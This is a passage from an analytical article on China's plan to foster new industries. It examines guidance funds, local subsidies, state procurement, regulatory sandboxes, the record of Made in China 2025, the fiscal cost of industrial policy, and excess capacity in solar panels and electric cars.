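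Bank lending is also far larger than the guidance fund. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, that loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Some banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Triolo sees this lending as the financing system behind the plan. That seems right for companies with steady sales, but a quantum startup with no revenue can't pay interest, even with a generous loan guarantee.

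### Zones, institutes and one city's subsidies

Chapter 5 calls for research institutes, testing centers and "pioneer zones". In EUCLERA's translation, the zones are to be located where universities and industry are already strong. The plan doesn't say how many zones there will be or what a company gains by moving to one.

Every province would like a zone, and Ren conceded that some places were following trends and crowding into the same fields. He said the NDRC would steer each toward a niche where it already had an advantage. The NDRC has tried this before with limited success. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes in DigiChina how local governments raced to build data centers to meet official targets, often without regard for demand or grid capacity.

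Local governments' incentives haven't changed much. A local government keeps part of the value-added tax from a factory on its territory, even if the customers are elsewhere, and its leaders get credit for the jobs. If ten cities each back a robot maker, each may be acting sensibly even though the country ends up with too many robot makers.

The national guidance fund has one sensible defense against this, which is that it doesn't require managers to invest a multiple of its money in a particular city, according to Xinhua. Many local funds do require this, so a startup may open an office it doesn't need in order to qualify. Local funds are also multiplying. In the summer of 2026, Wuhan's Optics Valley district announced four with 18 billion yuan, including 5 billion for future industries. It expects them to lead to over 300 billion yuan of investment, or nearly 17 yuan for each yuan it puts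 in, an even more optimistic forecast than Beijing's ten.

A city can pay companies directly, as Shenzhen does under its December 2023 subsidies for low-altitude aircraft. An eVTOL maker operating there can receive 15 million yuan, about the price of six EH216-S aircraft, once the aviation regulator has certified the design and production of its aircraft. A company that opens a delivery route for small drones can receive 200,000 yuan if it completes at least 5,000 flights in a year.

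It is better to pay companies for results than for promises, and a certificate from a national regulator is hard to fake. The delivery bonus is easier to exploit. It works out at up to 40 yuan a flight, several times what a courier earns for an order, and flights beyond the 5,000th on a route earn nothing extra. A company would collect the most by opening many routes and flying each just often enough to earn the bonus, whether or not customers want the deliveries.

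### The state as first customer

Hospitals and factories don't want to be the first to rely on an unproven machine, but makers need users to show that their machines work. The program to put humanoids to work addresses this partly by asking state-owned firms to open their workplaces to the robots. Chapter 4 of the plan promises better support for "first-unit, first-batch and first-version" products, meaning new equipment, materials and software that don't yet have a regular market.

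China has used insurance to protect the first buyers of new machines since 2015. The maker insures the machine against defects and the damage they cause, and the buyer is compensated if it fails. Under the original scheme, the central government paid 80% of the premium. On a machine worth 10 million yuan, with a premium at the 3% ceiling, the government would pay 240,000 yuan a year and the maker 60,000. The insurer also has to examine the machine closely before setting a price, which is a useful check.

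A newer procedure, in force since June 2024, lets a public body order a product that doesn't exist yet. The body pays several suppliers to develop it, compares the results and buys the first units from the winner. This would suit a lifting machine for public nursing homes, since no home could pay for the development alone.

Public buyers also favor domestic goods. Since January 2026 they have had to reduce the price of a Chinese-made product by 20% when they compare it with an imported one. A bid of 120,000 yuan for a Chinese-made product counts as 96,000 and beats a bid of 100,000 for an import. Products that foreign companies make in China qualify too. The rule hardly affects humanoids, because Chinese makers already have nearly the whole market. It could help Chinese makers of the refrigerators and amplifiers that quantum laboratories need more, if public universities accept equipment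 that may be less reliable.

By November 2026 officials had also narrowed the plan's long list of emerging industries to six future "pillars". *这5场发布会，传递了哪些信号* (Li, 2026) lists them as chips, aerospace, biomedicine, the low-altitude economy, energy storage and intelligent robots. *“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰* (China National Radio, 2026) reports that their output was close to 6 trillion yuan in 2025 and should double to more than 10 trillion by 2030. But a rise from 6 trillion to 10 trillion is only two-thirds, or about 11% a year, while doubling would take about 15% a year. Because the figure measures output, unsold robots would also count towards the target.

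### Sandboxes and triggers

The plan calls for exploring two kinds of regulation for new industries. In "sandbox" regulation, an authority lets a company try something that the ordinary rules forbid or don't cover, under supervision and within a set area and period. The company reports what happens, and the authority uses the results to write permanent rules. In "trigger-based" regulation, the authority leaves companies alone until something sets off an intervention.

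Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in DigiChina that law is part of the infrastructure for innovation. In Zhang's view, these passages correct a common mistake among foreign observers, who tend to see subsidies as the main driver of Chinese technology policy and law as irrelevant or an obstacle. A driverless car, for example, can't leave the laboratory until someone changes traffic rules that assume a driver. China's hierarchy can change national law, local permits and pilot zones together once it decides that an industry is strategic.

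Shenzhen's rules for driverless cars are a good example of such changes. Since August 2022, the owner or operator of a fully driverless car has been liable for an accident that is the car's fault, but can recover the money from the maker if a defect caused it. An injured person therefore knows whom to sue, and an insurer can set a price. There is not yet an equally clear rule for care-home robots that drop people.

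Zhang's main evidence is that robotaxis had reached more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, while US authorities had allowed commercial service in only six. Counting cities makes China look somewhat further ahead than it is. In late 2025 America's Waymo was giving around 450,000 paid rides a week, and Apollo Go, run by China's Baidu, about 250,000 at its peak. American regulators were slower to open new cities, but Waymo still grew faster in the cities where it already operated.

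Zhang acknowledges that trigger-based regulation can swing sharply and frighten investors, as it did in the crackdown on internet companies from late 2020. More recently, low-altitude approvals slowed after the June 2026 accident, which hurt EHang even though its aircraft wasn't involved.

Companies can plan for and insure against an inspection if the regulator announces in advance what will prompt one, for example two injuries per million hours of use, but not if officials decide after an accident how much harm is too much. The plan doesn't specify which approach to use. The question doesn't arise for brain implants, because the NMPA requires trials and approval before any sale.

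The government will set up AI sandboxes for different fields and speed up work on a general AI law, according to Xinhua's *国家发展改革委新闻发布会聚焦培育壮大新动能* (2026). A robot with a built-in large model could then fall under that law, the humanoid standards and the rules of any workplace it enters. Sandboxes may be most useful for finding where those rules conflict.

### What Made in China 2025 achieved

The closest precedent for the plan's industrial chapters is Made in China 2025, which the government issued in 2015 to raise ten advanced industries, including robots and aircraft, to world standards. Its results are uneven when measured against the numerical targets in the accompanying roadmaps.

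| Industry | Goal for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electric and plug-in hybrid cars | Yearly sales of 3 million by Chinese brands | Nearly 13 million in 2024, foreign brands included |
| Industrial robots | 70% of the home market for Chinese makers | 57% in 2024 |
| Chips | 70% of demand met at home | About 23% in 2023, foreign-owned plants included |
| Large airliners | 10% of the home market | About a dozen C919s delivered in 2024 |

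Overall scores depend on the method. The *South China Morning Post* reviewed more than 260 goals in 2024 and judged that China had met over 86%. Bloomberg's researchers assessed 13 technologies the same year and found China leading the world in five and catching up in seven. China did best with products such as batteries and solar panels, where it could learn by making huge numbers of similar items. It did worst with airliners and advanced chips, where a few foreign companies had decades of experience and the United States was restricting supplies.

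None of this shows that the policy caused the successes, because China was already strong in batteries and solar panels in 2015. Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li tested this in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022) by comparing listed companies that the policy targeted with other listed companies, before and after it began. Targeted companies seem to have received more subsidies for innovation, but the economists found little statistical evidence that they became more productive or profitable, spent more on research, or patented more. The study covers only the first few years and leaves out unlisted startups, so it may have missed later gains, but it's a bad sign that even research spending didn't clearly rise.

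Branstetter, Li and Mengjia Ren (2022) studied subsidies more broadly in *Picking Winners?*, using data on listed companies from 2007 to 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, and recipients did not become more productive afterwards. Officials may have been protecting jobs as much as promoting technology.

Shipbuilding offers a more useful lesson because the effects of different subsidies could be estimated separately. *China's Industrial Policy* (2019), by Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur, models how shipyards around the world enter, invest, produce and close, and estimates what would have happened without China's support after 2006. The policy raised China's share of the world market by more than 40%, but it also left the industry fragmented, with many idle yards. Subsidies for production and investment could be justified if market share was the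 aim, but subsidies for starting new yards were wasteful because they drew in small, inefficient companies. A city that pays another robot maker to set up, when China already has over 140, is repeating the least effective type of subsidy.

### What industrial policy costs

The International Monetary Fund's *Industrial Policy in China* (2025), by Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao, puts the cost of China's industrial policy at about 4% of GDP a year. Roughly half is cash subsidies and a third is tax relief, with cheap land and cheap credit making up the rest. The economists worked largely from company accounts and land sales, comparing favored industries with others.

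They then estimated the effect on productivity. When a subsidized factory hires workers and borrows money that another company would have used better, the country produces less with the same people and machines. In their model, this lowers total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital, by about 1.2%. That is a lasting reduction in the level, not a loss of 1.2% every year, and it is in addition to the money spent. However, a model of this kind can easily leave out benefits that take decades to appear, such as engineers who learn their trade at a subsidized company and leave to start a better one.

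An earlier estimate is much lower. In *Red Ink* (2022), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, put China's state support at no less than 1.73% of GDP in 2019, more than four times the American share of 0.39%. The figure is a minimum because the institute left out support it could not measure well.

Industrial policy costs China about 5.6 trillion yuan a year, or 4% of its 140 trillion yuan economy. The central government puts 10 billion yuan a year into the guidance fund, less than a five-hundredth of that total. Tax relief, land and local grants get fewer headlines than the fund but are a better guide to what the state spends on new industries.

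### Excess capacity, solar panels and electric cars

An industry has excess capacity when its factories can make much more than they can sell at a price that covers their costs. Solar power is the standard example for both critics and defenders of Chinese policy. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University reports in DigiChina that China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025, growth that hardly anyone had predicted. Chinese factories can now make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, over three times what China installed in its best year.

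Defenders reply that the subsidies gave the world very cheap clean electricity, and they have some good evidence that the subsidies were responsible. *Ray of Hope?* (2024), by Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, compared Chinese cities that supported their solar companies with similar cities that did not. Support for production and innovation led to lasting increases in output and patents. The harm came later, and much of it fell on other people. Prices fell below cost, and five of the largest solar makers cut almost a third of their workforce in 2024, about 87,000 jobs.

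Electric cars make a stronger case for state support, because the support per car shrank as the industry grew. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated total support at $231 billion from 2009 to 2023. Support per car fell from nearly $14,000 in 2018 to under $5,000 in 2023. Much of the money lowered prices for buyers, and cities such as Shanghai also gave them free license plates, which were otherwise very expensive. The state therefore built up demand as well as production, and carmakers had to compete because buyers could still reject a bad car.

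Public support for humanoids goes mostly to makers, training centers and trial sites. That may be unavoidable while the robots are slower than people, but it removes the market test that separated good electric cars from bad ones. Quantum computing doesn't yet have this problem because no machine is ready for mass production.

The plan accepts many of the critics' points. Chapter 4 calls for monitoring of production capacity with early warnings, action against "vicious competition", and an orderly exit for backward plants. It also says that industrial policy should become more universal and functional, which means helping any company that meets a condition, or paying for things that all companies use, instead of choosing favorites. But these changes are difficult because officials have to let local companies fail. If a mayor does so, the city loses jobs and tax revenue, while factories in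 other provinces benefit from higher prices.

Weak household demand makes all this worse. Chinese households consume only about 40% of GDP, which is low by world standards, so extra output must go into investment or exports, and foreign governments are increasingly putting tariffs on the exports. The plan promises to raise the household share markedly but sets no figure. The IMF's 4% of GDP comes to about 4,000 yuan a year per person. Critics want more of that money to go to pensions and health care, so that people feel safe enough to spend their savings.
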